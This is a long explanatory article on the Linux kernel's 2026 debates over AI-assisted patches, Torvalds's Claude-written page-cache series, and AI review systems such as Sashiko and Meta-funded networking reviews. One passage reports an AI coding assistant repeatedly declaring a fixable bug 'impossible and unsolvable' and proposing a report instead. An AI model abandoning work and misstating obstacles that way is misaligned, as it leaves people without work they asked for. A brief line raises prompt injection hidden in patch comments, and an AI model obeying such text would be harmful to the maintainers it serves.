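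Torvalds's January argument also counts against his later position. If the documentation is for good actors, it can include a request to disclose AI use, and it doesn't matter much that other people will ignore it. Pinchart made a similar argument in October. The best answer to him was the 10 percent figure, which suggested that many good actors were ignoring the request too.

### July: "fork it"

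The July thread on linux-media, the mailing list for camera and video drivers, was about using Sashiko, the AI review system. Pinchart raised the ethics of using LLMs in kernel development, and Torvalds joined to state the kernel's position.

"Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects," Torvalds wrote. Anyone who had a problem with that could "do the open-source thing and fork it", meaning copy the code and develop it separately, or "just walk away". In January he had wanted to keep the documentation out of the dispute. Now he took a side as the top-level maintainer, although in an email and not in the documentation.

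Torvalds thought nobody who had used AI could still doubt that it was useful, though he said this might not have been clear a year earlier. He admitted that AI could be "a somewhat painful tool", because it adds to maintainers' work and keeps finding embarrassing bugs. His solution was to make sure LLM tools helped maintainers. He wrote that nobody had to use AI, but that he would "very loudly ignore" people who argued against others using it.

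At the end of the same message, Torvalds wrote that the social side of open source was important and often motivating, but called it a "side benefit". He said the kernel was "NOT some kind of 'social warrior' project" and made its decisions "primarily based on technical merit". He was refusing to let ethical objections to AI decide kernel policy.

A reply of 16 July gives some idea of those objections. In it, Giacomo Tesio complained that the list didn't treat inclusiveness or the alienation of developers as relevant ethical issues. Tesio blamed the commercial interests of the Linux Foundation's members, which include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, and accused Torvalds of serving them. The Foundation does employ Torvalds, and some of its members have invested heavily in AI. But that bears only on his motives, not on whether his argument is sound.

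The July message doesn't fully answer Pinchart. Most of it defends the usefulness of AI, but someone can accept that a tool is useful and still think it's wrong to use. Torvalds didn't dispute any ethical claim. He said such claims were not the kernel's business, which he had the authority to say, but that doesn't rebut them.

It isn't quite accurate either, because the kernel already has rules unrelated to technical merit. Maintainers refuse excellent code if its licence is unsuitable, and the project has had a code of conduct since 2018. In Torvalds's defence, the project needs the licence rule to distribute Linux legally, and it adopted the code of conduct so that its members could work together. A rule against LLMs, by contrast, would impose one side's view on a question that sharply divides kernel developers.

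Torvalds's assurance that nobody had to use AI is more convincing for writing code than for the subject of the thread, AI comments on patches. Ida Holm can write her driver without an LLM, but it's harder for her to avoid one if an AI system comments on every patch sent to her mailing list and her maintainer expects an answer.

Anyone can legally fork the kernel, but a fork would do little for people who want a kernel without AI-written code. They would have to give up almost all new fixes and features, or find the AI-assisted commits and leave them out. The Assisted-by tag marked only some of those commits even before the Prague summit. Torvalds presumably knew that few people would try to fork the kernel for this reason.

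They would also have to decide what counted as AI. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that developers had used neural networks as early as 2018 to find bug fixes worth copying into the long-term support kernels. He warned in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026) that a carelessly worded ban on everything built with AI-assisted tools would force people back to the kernel in Debian 8, a Linux distribution from 2015. This is a good argument against vague bans, but not against a ban on LLM-written code, because the 2018 models only selected existing commits.

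### October: compilers and text editors

By 13 October the discussion had turned to the tag. Torvalds wrote that he didn't understand "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'", Linuxiac reported. He sarcastically told Pinchart to stop using compilers and write his patches in assembly language. A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, while a programmer using assembly language writes those instructions almost one by one. According to Linux Stans, Torvalds also told Pinchart to write his commit messages without a text editor.

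Those hardships were supposed to prove that Pinchart knew what he was doing. "Do you not see how UTTERLY STUPID those kinds of rules would be?" Torvalds asked. He expected contributors to do their best and understand their work, whatever tools they used.

Pinchart does not seem to have asked for a ban. Linux Stans wrote that he wanted to replace the tag with another way of disclosing AI use, and Linuxiac wrote that he wanted clear expectations even if some contributors ignored them. The French report *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA* says he wanted contributors to keep declaring their use of AI tools, and OpenNET's Russian account is much the same. A project needs disclosure only if it expects people to keep sending AI-assisted patches.

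Torvalds's examples leave some doubt. "Don't use AI for X" suggests a rule about one job, and he specifically mentioned commit messages. Somebody in the thread may have suggested that contributors write those themselves to show that they understood the change. That would have restricted tools, though only narrowly. None of the four reports attributes such a proposal to Pinchart, and even this rule would have let Claude write all the code.

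The kernel does have an AI ban in its staging tree, which holds drivers that still need work. The October thread was about a documentation patch for the whole project.

### The argument, premise by premise

Without the sarcasm, Torvalds's reply contains a short argument:

1. Contributors must understand the code they submit.
2. Using a tool doesn't prove that they understand it or that they don't.
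3. A rule about tools therefore tests the wrong thing.

Hardly anyone in these debates disputed the first premise, which was already part of the kernel's written rules.

The second premise is also true as stated. People have always copied code they didn't understand from other drivers without AI. An LLM can also improve a developer's understanding. Slashdot mentioned that Torvalds had used AI to understand patches he found hard to follow.

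Torvalds didn't entirely stick to this premise. He ended his message by saying that the people he respects and calls intelligent "are not the ones that shy away from using new and interesting tools". But if using a tool is no evidence of competence, a developer's refusal to use LLMs can't be evidence of incompetence. Someone who refuses for ethical reasons may understand the kernel well.

The conclusion follows only if the sole purpose of a rule about tools is to find out whether people understand their code. That assumption is the argument's weakest point as a case against disclosure, because disclosure has other purposes. Jonathan Corbet wanted to be able to trace bugs to LLMs, and Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to know how to review a patch. The advisory board's guidelines have another reason. As Constantin summarised them, tools increase the number of contributions while reviewers' time stays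 scarce, and knowing which parts came from a tool saves some of that time. Torvalds could accept all of these reasons and still say that contributors should use whatever tools they like.

### Is an LLM like a compiler?

Sasha Levin compared LLMs to compilers more than a year before Torvalds did. In his June 2025 talk, according to LWN, he described an LLM as the next generation of "fancy compiler". He also explained that an LLM differs from a compiler in an important way, because it chooses each next word by probability. If asked to complete a sentence about the language the Linux kernel is written in, it will almost certainly answer C, but there is a small chance it will say Rust or Python.

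A compiler works by fixed rules. If Holm compiles the same source twice with the same version and settings, she should get the same machine instructions, and they should do what her source says. So kernel developers review the source and rarely look at the instructions.

An LLM works one step earlier and writes the source. If Holm asks it to make the driver report humidity as well as temperature, her request doesn't include the register's address, its byte order or what to do when a reading fails. The model has to get these details from the chip's manual, from similar drivers or by guessing. Renner can't check them by reading her request, so he has to read the code.

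Stoakes used an LLM to speed up kernel builds, mostly by running jobs in parallel that had run one at a time. Each of his commits carried the Assisted-by tag. Linux Magazine's *AI Fixes Linux Bottlenecks Using “Hideous” Code* reports that the improvements were real but that he called much of the generated code "hideous". He had to check it all, rewrite much of it and heavily edit the comments, commit messages and cover letter. Programmers don't normally rewrite a compiler's output before using it.

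Torvalds had a similar experience in August, when he used AI to fix a bug in Intel's Xe graphics driver. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* says that he had to start the machine 18 times to find a one-line fix. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced on 22 August, Torvalds wrote that the assistant had called the problem "impossible and unsolvable" several times and wanted to write a report about it instead. He made it continue, and it kept adding debugging code and analysing the results. A less experienced developer might well have believed the assistant and given up.

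Torvalds's best reply is that he used the compiler to make a smaller point. A C programmer who has never written assembly language can still understand her program, so giving up the compiler would prove nothing. In the same way, Holm can understand a driver she didn't type. The kernel's rules also already address the difference between LLMs and compilers by requiring people to review the source, whoever or whatever wrote it.

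This reply supports the claim that AI users can be competent. It doesn't show that reviewers can treat an LLM like any other tool, because Renner still has more reason to check the details of generated code.

### A rule about disclosure

Under a ban, Holm could not use Claude at all, whereas a disclosure rule means she can use it for everything but should say so. The equivalent rule for compilers would be to name the compiler, and Linux already does something like this. Each kernel contains the name and version of the compiler that built it and prints them when it starts. Developers find this useful when a bug turns out to come from the compiler, and nobody sees it as a ban on compilers.

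Torvalds could answer that disclosure can work like a ban if people suffer for disclosing, and the reactions of reviewers like Koolstra and Kozlowski give him some support. This is a much better argument than the one about compilers, because it addresses the rule that existed. But it depends on how maintainers treat people who disclose, and maintainers could change that.

Low compliance is another good reason to remove the tag, and a maintainer can accept that reason without thinking that LLMs are like compilers.

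### Tool use as weak evidence

Renner can't see whether Holm understands her patch, so he has to rely on signs, which can be useful without being proof. Suppose that half of the patches he gets from strangers are AI-written, and that senders understand 90 percent of the handwritten patches and 60 percent of the AI-written ones. These rates are invented, but some gap is plausible, because a person can generate a patch without reading it but can hardly write one by hand without doing so.

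Renner can also ask a question about the code. Suppose people who understand their patch answer well 95 percent of the time, and people who don't understand it answer well 20 percent of the time.

| What Renner knows about a stranger's patch | Chance that the sender understands it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| An LLM wrote it | 60% |
| An LLM wrote it, and the sender answered a question well | 88% |
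| The same, but the sender may have got the answer from an LLM | 64% |

The first three rows mostly support Torvalds. Learning about the LLM lowers Renner's estimate by 15 points, while one good answer raises it by 28, so if Renner can ask only one question, he should ask about the code rather than the tools.

The last row is a problem for Torvalds. A sender who doesn't understand the patch can paste Renner's question into the model and send back its reply. If that produces a good answer 80 percent of the time, a good answer raises Renner's estimate only from 60 to 64 percent. The direct test of understanding works best on people who answer for themselves. Renner could ask the sender to try something on the real sensor, but that takes more of everybody's time.

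Time also limits the direct test. Renner can question one stranger closely, but a team as busy as Jakub Kicinski's can't do that for hundreds of patches. Knowing which tools contributors used could help the team decide whom to question first.

So Torvalds's critics can fairly say that tool use is weak evidence of understanding. But the table applies only if Renner knows that an LLM wrote the patch, and he seldom learned that from the tag when the patch came from a stranger.

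### Torvalds's own patches

A series of 10 patches that Torvalds wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good test of his argument. He posted it on 13 October, the day he answered Pinchart.

The patches change how Linux reads files that many programs use at once. The kernel keeps recently read data in memory, in the page cache. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) explains that each read updates a counter when it takes hold of the cached data and again when it releases it. When many threads (parallel strands of a program) read the same file, they all have to update the same counter, and they slow each other down. Matthew Wilcox, another kernel developer, had raised the problem in 2024 because of a customer's workload, and several people had already tried to fix it.

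Torvalds's version lets some reads skip the counter. It uses a kernel mechanism called Read-Copy-Update to make this safe. When data leaves the cache, the kernel waits a short time before reusing the memory, so that a thread still copying the data doesn't read something else. This leaves more memory idle for a moment.

An earlier version, with eight patches, appeared in his public repository on 10 October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) gives his results for threads repeatedly reading 16 bytes from one cached file:

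| Threads | Reads per second before | Reads per second after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 8 million | Nearly 9 million |
| 4, on separate cores | 9 to 12 million | 25 to 26 million |
| 8 | About 10 million | 30 to 33 million |

Before the change, the counter slowed reads so much that eight threads together managed only about a quarter more than a single thread. Torvalds measured this on a four-core laptop with some security protections turned off. The patches also made some other reads slower, especially when the data wasn't in the cache.

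Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* later reported a 23-fold gain in a synthetic benchmark, a test designed to expose one particular problem. The shared counter would be a bigger bottleneck on a machine with more cores, which may explain why this figure is so much higher than the laptop's. Torvalds warned that "no real load" would show such a gain, so the figure is a poor guide to how much faster Linux would become for ordinary users.

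His commit message of 10 October was open about his use of AI. He wrote that the code, the test programs, the review behind his list of known problems and the first draft of the message "were done with an LLM coding assistant (Claude Code) under my direction". He also put "with-llm" in the branch name. He had run the measurements on his own machine. Much of the rest of the message covered unresolved problems, such as possible regressions and the downsides of delaying memory reuse.

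This is almost exactly what the advisory board's guidelines ask for. It also shows that Torvalds doesn't object to disclosure itself. On 13 October he defended people's freedom to use AI, three days after telling readers in detail how he had used it.

Reviewers then found a race condition in the patches, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. They also raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory when it runs short. Torvalds handed further work to Kiryl Shutsemau, a kernel developer who had worked on the same bottleneck before, according to a New Stack report that Slashdot quoted.

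Experienced developers also introduce race conditions when they write code by hand, especially code that avoids counters and locks in order to run faster, so this one doesn't show that Torvalds failed to understand his patches or that Claude was to blame. The case doesn't support a ban either, because the patches offered a promising approach to a problem that others had struggled with, and ordinary review caught the bug before they went into the mainline.

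But it does show that understanding is a matter of degree. Torvalds knows the kernel as well as anyone, directed the work, measured the results and listed its weaknesses, and the patches still had a serious bug. Whether he understood the code has no simple answer, and a maintainer couldn't have settled it by asking him a question or two, so reviewers had to examine the code itself.

Torvalds seems to put a lot of work into checking what AI gives him. According to LWN's summit report, which LPAR quotes, he ends every session with a clean-up pass that takes a couple of hours and includes checking that the code matches the comments. But the AI carries out this pass too, so it can miss the same things twice.

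He also told an audience in Prague on 9 October, "I use AI to do the things that I'm bad at". According to Rudra, his example was the interface for a guitar pedal, a hobby project where mistakes hurt nobody. Using AI this way in the kernel would be risky, because people are least able to check AI-written code in the areas they know least about. At the same event, Torvalds said that the load AI puts on maintainers had become a real problem.

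Torvalds sensibly handed the work over to Shutsemau, since he normally merges other people's code and now had a specialist to take over. A newcomer couldn't count on the same help. If Holm generated a complicated patch series and left other people to repair it, she would add to the load he was talking about. Kernel developers can handle this from Torvalds because he does it rarely and labels the result as an experiment.

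His disclosure also gave reviewers information unrelated to his competence. They learned that Claude had reviewed the code as well as written it, so the list of known problems wasn't an independent check. Without the disclosure, they could reasonably have assumed that Torvalds had compiled the list from his own review. Claude's part in the review was worth knowing about in a patch from the project's most trusted developer, and a rule requiring only that contributors understand their code wouldn't have required him to mention it.

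## How do AI systems review kernel patches, and what does Meta supply?

Torvalds chose to have Claude review his page-cache patches before he published them. Ida Holm, the fictional driver developer, has less choice, because an AI system will probably look for bugs in any patches she emails to one of the bigger kernel mailing lists, even if she has never used an LLM.

Sashiko is the best known of these systems. Roman Gushchin of Google announced it on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026). He and his colleagues had spent several months building it, mostly with Google's own coding agent. They transferred ownership to the Linux Foundation, and Google provides the computing for the public service. Meta supports separate AI reviews that the networking developers run.

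### What the model receives

Sashiko monitors the public mailing-list archive for new patches. For each one, it gives an LLM the patch, instructions for reviewing it and code from the rest of the kernel. The extra code is needed because many bugs can't be found from the changed lines alone. Holm's new function, for example, may look fine on its own, but another part of the kernel may call it at a moment when waiting for the sensor isn't allowed.

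At its launch, the public service used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and covered every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. Sashiko also works with Claude and other models. The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the project's own description of the software, warns that Sashiko may send file contents, related commits and large parts of the git history to the company that provides the model. This hardly matters for Holm's patches, which are already public, but a developer who runs Sashiko on an unannounced security fix gives an outside company early notice of the vulnerability.

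Chris Mason wrote the first version of the instructions, or prompts. He is a Meta engineer best known for creating the Btrfs file system, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Developer Chris Mason's New Initiative*. Google's system therefore relied on a Meta employee's work from the start. Some prompts apply to the whole kernel and others to one subsystem. Gushchin thought a short list of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code would help a lot, but that long documentation could make the reviews worse.

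Jakub Kicinski, the networking maintainer, found one such gap in January 2026. AI reviewers kept missing that callers of napi_consume_skb(), which frees a network packet's buffer, must pass a real value for its budget argument. Kicinski wrote a proper explanatory comment for the function to see whether that would help. In *net* (2026), Jason Xing, another networking developer, approved the patch and agreed that more comments like this made sense.

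On 26 May Kicinski posted ten patches that updated old networking documentation, hoping the review tools could use the same instructions as people instead of a separate collection of prompts. The updates have some value even if the tools disappoint, because newcomers can read the documentation too.

### How Sashiko looks for bugs

Sashiko has a model go through the patch seven times, looking for a different kind of problem each time. The examples in the last column are invented for Holm's driver.

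| Stage | What the model looks for | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Bad design, or changes that break existing programs | Humidity appears in a unit that existing programs don't expect |
| 2. Commit message | Missing pieces and side effects that the message doesn't mention | The message promises both readings, but one path returns only the temperature |
| 3. Execution | Logic errors and unhandled failures | The driver ignores an error code |
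| 4. Resources | Memory that the code never releases, or uses after releasing it | A failed reading leaves a buffer allocated |
| 5. Locking | Deadlocks and clashes between threads | Two programs read the sensor at once and get mixed-up values |
| 6. Security | Access outside a buffer, or leaked data | The driver copies uninitialised memory to the user |
| 7. Hardware | Incorrect register access or memory ordering | The driver reads the two bytes of the humidity value in the wrong order |

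In the seventh stage, the model can't determine which register holds the humidity reading if it has neither the chip's manual nor code for a similar sensor. In that case, Paul Renner, Holm's maintainer, still has to check the address or trust her.

These stages produce a long list of possible problems, many of them overlapping. The eighth stage merges the duplicates, and the ninth compares the remaining problems with ones the model dismissed earlier. For instance, the locking stage may report that nothing protects the humidity register, although an earlier stage dismissed the same problem because the calling function already holds a lock. Sashiko then checks the code and drops the report if the lock is there.

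In the tenth stage, the model checks the remaining findings, removes more false alarms and estimates how serious each problem is. The last stage turns the findings into a polite email with comments between the quoted lines of the patch, much like a human reviewer's.

Checking a suspected bug against the code is a sensible filter, but the same model normally raises the suspicion, dismisses it and checks it again. If the model is wrong about how a kernel function works, it may well repeat the mistake at every stage.

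### Who sees the review

At first people could read Sashiko's reviews only on its website. Gushchin planned to add email reviews, which each subsystem could opt into and have sent to the patch's author, its maintainers, volunteers, or everyone on the list. Version 0.2.5 came with a separate mailing-list address for the automated reviews. In a subsystem that hasn't opted in, Holm might have to look up her patch on the website to learn that Sashiko had found a bug in it.

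The networking maintainers treated AI reviews as a tool mainly for themselves. In January, Russell King, a long-standing kernel developer, complained that contributors couldn't see the reviews for about nine hours, or more like 19 in his time zone. Kicinski answered that the checks were for maintainers, and that it would be great if somebody built a public test system for contributors (King and Kicinski's exchange in *net*, 2026). By February the networking maintainers were trying to screen the AI reviews in advance. Delaying the reviews can spare contributors some nonsensical comments, but it also makes them wait most of a working day.

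Contributors can avoid the wait by running a review before they post. Sashiko has a local mode that sends no email. The networking subsystem also publishes Mason's prompts with directions for using them. According to NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, the model writes its findings to a file formatted as an email reply. For large patches, a preprocessing step gathers the relevant code first so the model doesn't have to search for it. Either way, Holm needs access to a capable model, which costs money.

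### 53.6 percent of which bugs?

According to the Linux Foundation's description, Sashiko running on Gemini 3.1 Pro found 53.6 percent of the bugs in an unfiltered test set drawn from the latest 1,000 mainline commits with a Fixes tag. Each tag names the commit that introduced the bug, so a tester can give Sashiko that commit and check whether its review mentions the problem that was later fixed.

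With 1,000 bugs, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points either way. Gushchin's team had scored in the low 30s a couple of months before the announcement. He credited the improvement to better models, changes to the review stages and better subsystem prompts. He didn't expect any system to reach 100 percent, because some bugs, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are nearly impossible to spot by reading code.

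Human reviewers had missed every bug in the set, so finding half of them is a very good result. The project's description also calls Sashiko "already above the human level" in some sense, but that comparison is unfair to human reviewers, who score zero on this test however good they are. When a reviewer catches a bug in a patch, the author fixes it before the patch becomes a commit, so the bug never needs a Fixes tag and isn't included in the test.

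Suppose a batch of patches contains 1,000 bugs and human reviewers catch 700 of them. Sashiko finds 53.6 percent of the remaining 300, or about 161, which brings the total to 861. The test doesn't show how many of the 700 bugs caught by humans Sashiko would also have found. If it found 40 percent of them, it would have caught 441 bugs by itself, far fewer than the human reviewers did. The published figure is therefore good evidence for adding Sashiko to human review, but very little evidence for replacing human reviewers with it.

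The set also includes only bugs that somebody has found and fixed, so it may underrepresent those that stay hidden for years. Each bug counts equally, whether it crashes servers or misprints a debugging message. Some of the fixes might have been in Gemini's training data, which would have made the test easier, and Gushchin didn't say in the announcement whether his team had checked for this. He did say the project "desperately" needed better benchmarks. His own score had risen by about 20 points in two months, so a figure from early 2026 is probably out of date.

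### False alarms and old bugs

Sashiko's false-alarm rate is less certain than the 53.6 percent figure. The project's description puts it "well within 20% range", based on a limited number of reviews checked by hand, and adds that most of the doubtful findings fall into a grey area. In March Gushchin wrote that Sashiko was rarely dead wrong but sometimes nitpicked or reported too many trivial issues.

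Later fixes show which kernel code had bugs, but developers keep no list of code known to be correct. Gushchin suggested that they assemble a set of carefully checked commits, on which any reported problem would count as a false alarm.

In *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, Kicinski (2026) reported a similar rate for networking, where the AI reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting about 13 percent of the time. He took that number from the subsystem's internal graphs on 12 February, a month before Google announced Sashiko, so it applies to an earlier system that used Mason's prompts.

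Even a fairly low rate of wrong findings is noticeable to the person who gets the email. If one finding in five is wrong and the mistakes are independent, a review with three findings has a 49 percent chance of including at least one wrong one. Holm knows her driver and can probably tell which finding is wrong. A beginner might trust a confidently worded email and change working code unnecessarily, and Kicinski admitted that the AI's reviews had misled some submitters.

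Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so patch authors sometimes receive correct reports of bugs that were there before their change. Brian Exelbierd, who analysed data from Sashiko's public interface, found that most reviews contained no such reports, but those that did often had several, according to LWN's *Exelbierd*. He also wanted to know whether Sashiko reports the same old bug each time somebody changes the code near it. One LWN reader wondered whether his method undercounted reports of existing bugs.

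Gushchin considered moving old bugs out of the reviews and into a database for maintainers. But in April he worried that many would stay there forever, because mentioning a bug to someone already working on the file makes a fix more likely. He was probably right, but it is still a lot to ask of Holm, who set out to add humidity readings and would also be given a list of someone else's bugs.

### More work for contributors

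Gushchin, Mason, Josef Bacik and Sasha Levin led a session on LLM review in spring 2026. Its practical problems had been on the mailing lists since January, when King was trying to get a series of 22 networking patches accepted. He valued the AI reviews because they found real issues he couldn't test for. But the AI seemed to find only one issue in a patch per review, so he had to fix it, post all 22 patches again and wait for the next review.

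Kicinski (2026), in *net*, put the cost of review at about $2 a patch, and King calculated that each new version of his series would cost $44. King asked whether he should post one every weekday, which would cost $220 a week. Kicinski thought he should carry on, and advised keeping a series under 15 patches and sending the trivial ones separately, which was already recommended in networking for other reasons.

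The AI reports different bugs on different days because it chooses what to investigate in a somewhat random order and stops when it runs out of tokens, the pieces of text that an LLM processes and its provider charges for. Suppose a patch has four bugs, and each review has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that the reviews have found all four is 32 percent after two versions of the patch and 59 percent after three. Mason reworked the system early in 2026 to gather the relevant code in advance and divide the work between several agents, so that each review could cover more.

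The 7.0 cycle was the first in which networking ran an AI review on every submission. The average series went through 2.24 versions, up from 1.96 in the previous cycle. Kicinski took this as support for the view that getting code merged had become harder because the AI catches more issues. That is plausible, but the average for single patches, which the AI also reviewed, fell slightly from 1.37 to 1.32. The AI may not have caused the increase, but if it did, the extra work seems to have fallen mainly on people with large series like King's.

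In March, a few days after the Sashiko bot became public, memory-management maintainer Andrew Morton proposed requiring patch authors to respond to its feedback. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers under Morton objected, according to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*.

Morton's rule would have stopped authors from ignoring real bugs, a serious benefit when the tool can find half of the bugs that humans miss. It would also have made them reply to every false alarm. Human reviewers spend time on each comment, so they are less likely to make a careless one, whereas Sashiko can generate an extra comment with almost no effort. A fairer rule might apply only to comments that a maintainer has read and endorsed, though that would put the work back on the maintainer.

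### What Meta pays for

The headline of Hackaday's October report on the tag ended with "Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews". In the report, Posch wrote that Kicinski had secured a budget for "using Meta's LLMs", and that several frontier models (the most capable ones available) checked each patch. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because the leading models come from several companies.

In a message of 18 August, Kicinski wrote that "we secured sufficient LLM budget and access (thank you Meta!)", according to davidgerard, who posted the quotation on social media with a mocking poem. The budget and access were for reviewing each patch with multiple frontier models, which Kicinski said eliminated some hallucinations, meaning problems that a model made up. The quoted passage doesn't name the models or say that they are Meta's.

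His earlier messages make it fairly clear what he meant. On 28 April, in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?*, Kicinski (2026) told a contributor that it would be ideal to run Sashiko on "all three of the major LLM models" and combine the results. Networking's Sashiko ran on Claude and Google's ran on Gemini, and they found different things. Networking couldn't run all three because it was "cost prohibitive". By August, cost was no longer an obstacle, and he thanked Meta.

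So Meta supplies money and access, and most of the models are probably other companies', though Meta's own may be among them. In *Networking deletions for 7.1*, Kicinski (2026) compared Gemini with Claude, Codex and "whatever the Meta one is called externally", so he evidently knew how Meta's model performed. But there is no good evidence that networking's reviews depend on it, and "Meta's LLMs" is at best a misleading description of the arrangement. It's unclear whether Meta pays the bills directly or lets the maintainers use its corporate accounts. Kicinski works for Meta, so either would be easy to arrange.

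Kicinski arranged the reviews only for networking, his own part of the kernel, but Hackaday's headline attributes them to the whole kernel. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs* connects his complaint about the workload with the networking changes for that release.

| | Google's public service | Networking's own reviews |
|---|---|---|
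| Software | Sashiko | Mason's prompts at first, and a separate copy of Sashiko by April 2026 |
| Models | Gemini | Claude in April, multiple frontier models by August |
| Who supports it | Google | Meta, according to the August message |
| What it reviews | Patches on the main kernel list and several others | Networking patches |

The table also shows that networking was running its own copy of Sashiko in April, and there is no sign that it had switched by August. A networking patch can therefore get two reviews, one paid for by Google and the other by Meta.

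Posch also treats the August message as a follow-up to Torvalds's July defence of AI review. Sashiko did set off the July exchange (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*), but Kicinski was writing a month later about a different subsystem.

### Why several models help

Kicinski realised in April that different models catch different types of bugs. Gemini easily spotted mistakes in using the kernel's interface for direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. Claude, Codex and Meta's model all missed them. Gushchin (2026), in *Networking deletions for 7.1*, replied that ideally they would run all the best models and combine the results.

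How maintainers combine the models' findings greatly affects how many bugs they catch and how many false alarms they get. Suppose that two models each find half of the bugs, independently of each other. If the maintainers report everything that either model finds, they catch 75 percent of the bugs but also get both models' false alarms. If they report only what both models find, they avoid most of the false alarms but catch only 25 percent of the bugs, and they miss every memory-access mistake that only Gemini notices.

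A better method is to have one model find a problem and another check it against the code. A problem Gemini finds is then kept if Claude confirms it, even if Claude would never have noticed it unprompted. The final sweep Kicinski suggested over the combined results could work this way. He didn't explain in the quoted passage which method networking had adopted by August, and "eliminates some hallucinations" could describe either one.

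Using more models doesn't remove the trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms. Gushchin said it was easy to make Sashiko more cautious or more creative, but that doing so had drawbacks and the real solution was a better model. His team had seen a big improvement when it moved from Gemini 3.0 to 3.1.

### What maintainers still decide

Both systems can only comment on a patch, and a maintainer decides what to do about the comments. King asked in January whether the networking maintainers would ever merge code while AI review was still flagging problems in it. Kicinski replied that whether a comment came from an AI mattered less than whether they knowingly merged code with issues, which he guessed they rarely did.

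This gives the bot some influence over the result but no formal power. Renner will hold back Holm's patch if he believes the bot's comment, just as he would for a human reviewer's, but he can ignore the comment if he thinks it is wrong. A tired maintainer with hundreds of patches to read may not form his own opinion, however, and then the bot has in effect made the decision.

In August, Kicinski planned to go further and let LLMs take over "the busy work", according to other quotations from his message. They would manage the list of pending patches, send out common complaints about procedure and edit commit messages. They might also apply patches that already had Reviewed-by tags from people the maintainers trusted. Hackaday listed creating and editing commit messages among the uses of the new budget, but Kicinski wrote only about starting to shift the focus to such work, and the quoted passage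 doesn't mention writing the messages.

Letting an LLM apply patches would be the biggest change. One person who replied to davidgerard asked whether kernel developers had learned nothing from XZ Utils, a compression package in which a contributor planted a backdoor after spending years earning the maintainer's trust. The comparison is partly fair. Kicinski's plan still requires a trusted human to review the patch, but it would remove a second human check. At present Renner also looks at the patch before he applies it, so an attacker who has fooled the reviewer still has to get past him.

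The ban on sign-offs by AI agents would also be an obstacle. If an LLM applied Holm's patches, Renner would have to either check them before adding his name, which would save him less time, or sign off on patches he hadn't read. The software would need to confirm that a Reviewed-by tag came from the person it names, since anyone can type one into an email. It would also be reading text from strangers, some of whom might hide instructions to the LLM in a comment.

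The remaining chores on Kicinski's list are much safer to give to a bot, because if it wrongly tells Holm that her subject line is too long, she loses a minute.

### Scarce reviewers and company money

Replies to davidgerard's post bluntly criticized the arrangement. One compared it to a "protection racket", in which the companies behind the flood of poor AI patches now supply the AI that deals with it. Volunteers who want to work on Linux would have to satisfy tools that large companies pay for, and the maintainers could struggle if the companies stopped paying.

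The reply is that the kernel lacks reviewers more than anything else. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, and that coding agents don't speed up development on their own. They work for Google, which sells access to Gemini, so they have an interest in saying this. But maintainers with nothing to sell describe the same shortage. On 2 July the BPF maintainers asked people not to spam their "few overloaded maintainers and reviewers". They complained of patches where an AI had found the bug and written the fix, and a human had sent it on without much thought. Three out of four of these were wrong, according to *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs* (2026). They advised having another LLM review such a patch first and asking it whether the bug needed fixing at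 all.

Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* that a memory-management reviewer gave up the role over the same problem, saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Refusing Meta's money wouldn't have stopped those patches, since the people sending them can use whichever model they like, and it would have left the maintainers with fewer ways to deal with them.

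AI review also creates some of the work it is supposed to reduce. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* describes how bug fixes kept arriving in Linux 7.2 as late as its seventh release candidate, when they have usually slowed down. Many of these fixes were valuable, but somebody still had to review each one. Bots also add to reviewers' work when they find old bugs in drivers nobody maintains.

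Networking relied on Meta long before August. In the 7.0 cycle, Meta's employees did more reviewing on the networking list than any other company's, slightly ahead of Red Hat's, and Kicinski did far more than any other individual. If Meta lost interest in Linux, losing these reviewers would hurt networking far more than losing its LLM budget. Companies have long funded kernel development, and Corbet (2026) noted in *Development tools* that the project had often under-invested in its own tools, so it isn't surprising that companies ended up building them.

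The budget would also be fairly easy to replace. At the January price of $2 per review, reviewing all 18,765 commits in Linux 7.3 an average of 2.24 times each would cost about $84,000, or about $250,000 with three models. This rough estimate leaves out patches that nobody merged, applies networking's average for a series to the whole kernel, and assumes that three models cost three times as much as one. Several companies that depend on Linux could easily afford that, but a volunteer couldn't, and in January networking couldn't afford to give contributors open access.

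Switching to another supplier looks manageable too. Sashiko and Mason's prompts are open source, and the software works with models from several companies. If Meta withdrew, the networking maintainers could go back to Claude alone, as in April, and would lose only some accuracy.

People who had stopped reviewing because the bot does it would be harder to replace. Kicinski called discouraging human participation his main concern about AI reviews. Human reviewing declined slightly in the first cycle with full AI coverage, and the share of reviews across company lines fell by 2 percent. He hoped that the AI wasn't responsible. One winter cycle with 20.9 percent fewer networking commits isn't enough to tell, but the risk is real, because beginners learn the code partly by reviewing other people's patches and have less reason to start if a bot always finds the easy mistakes first.

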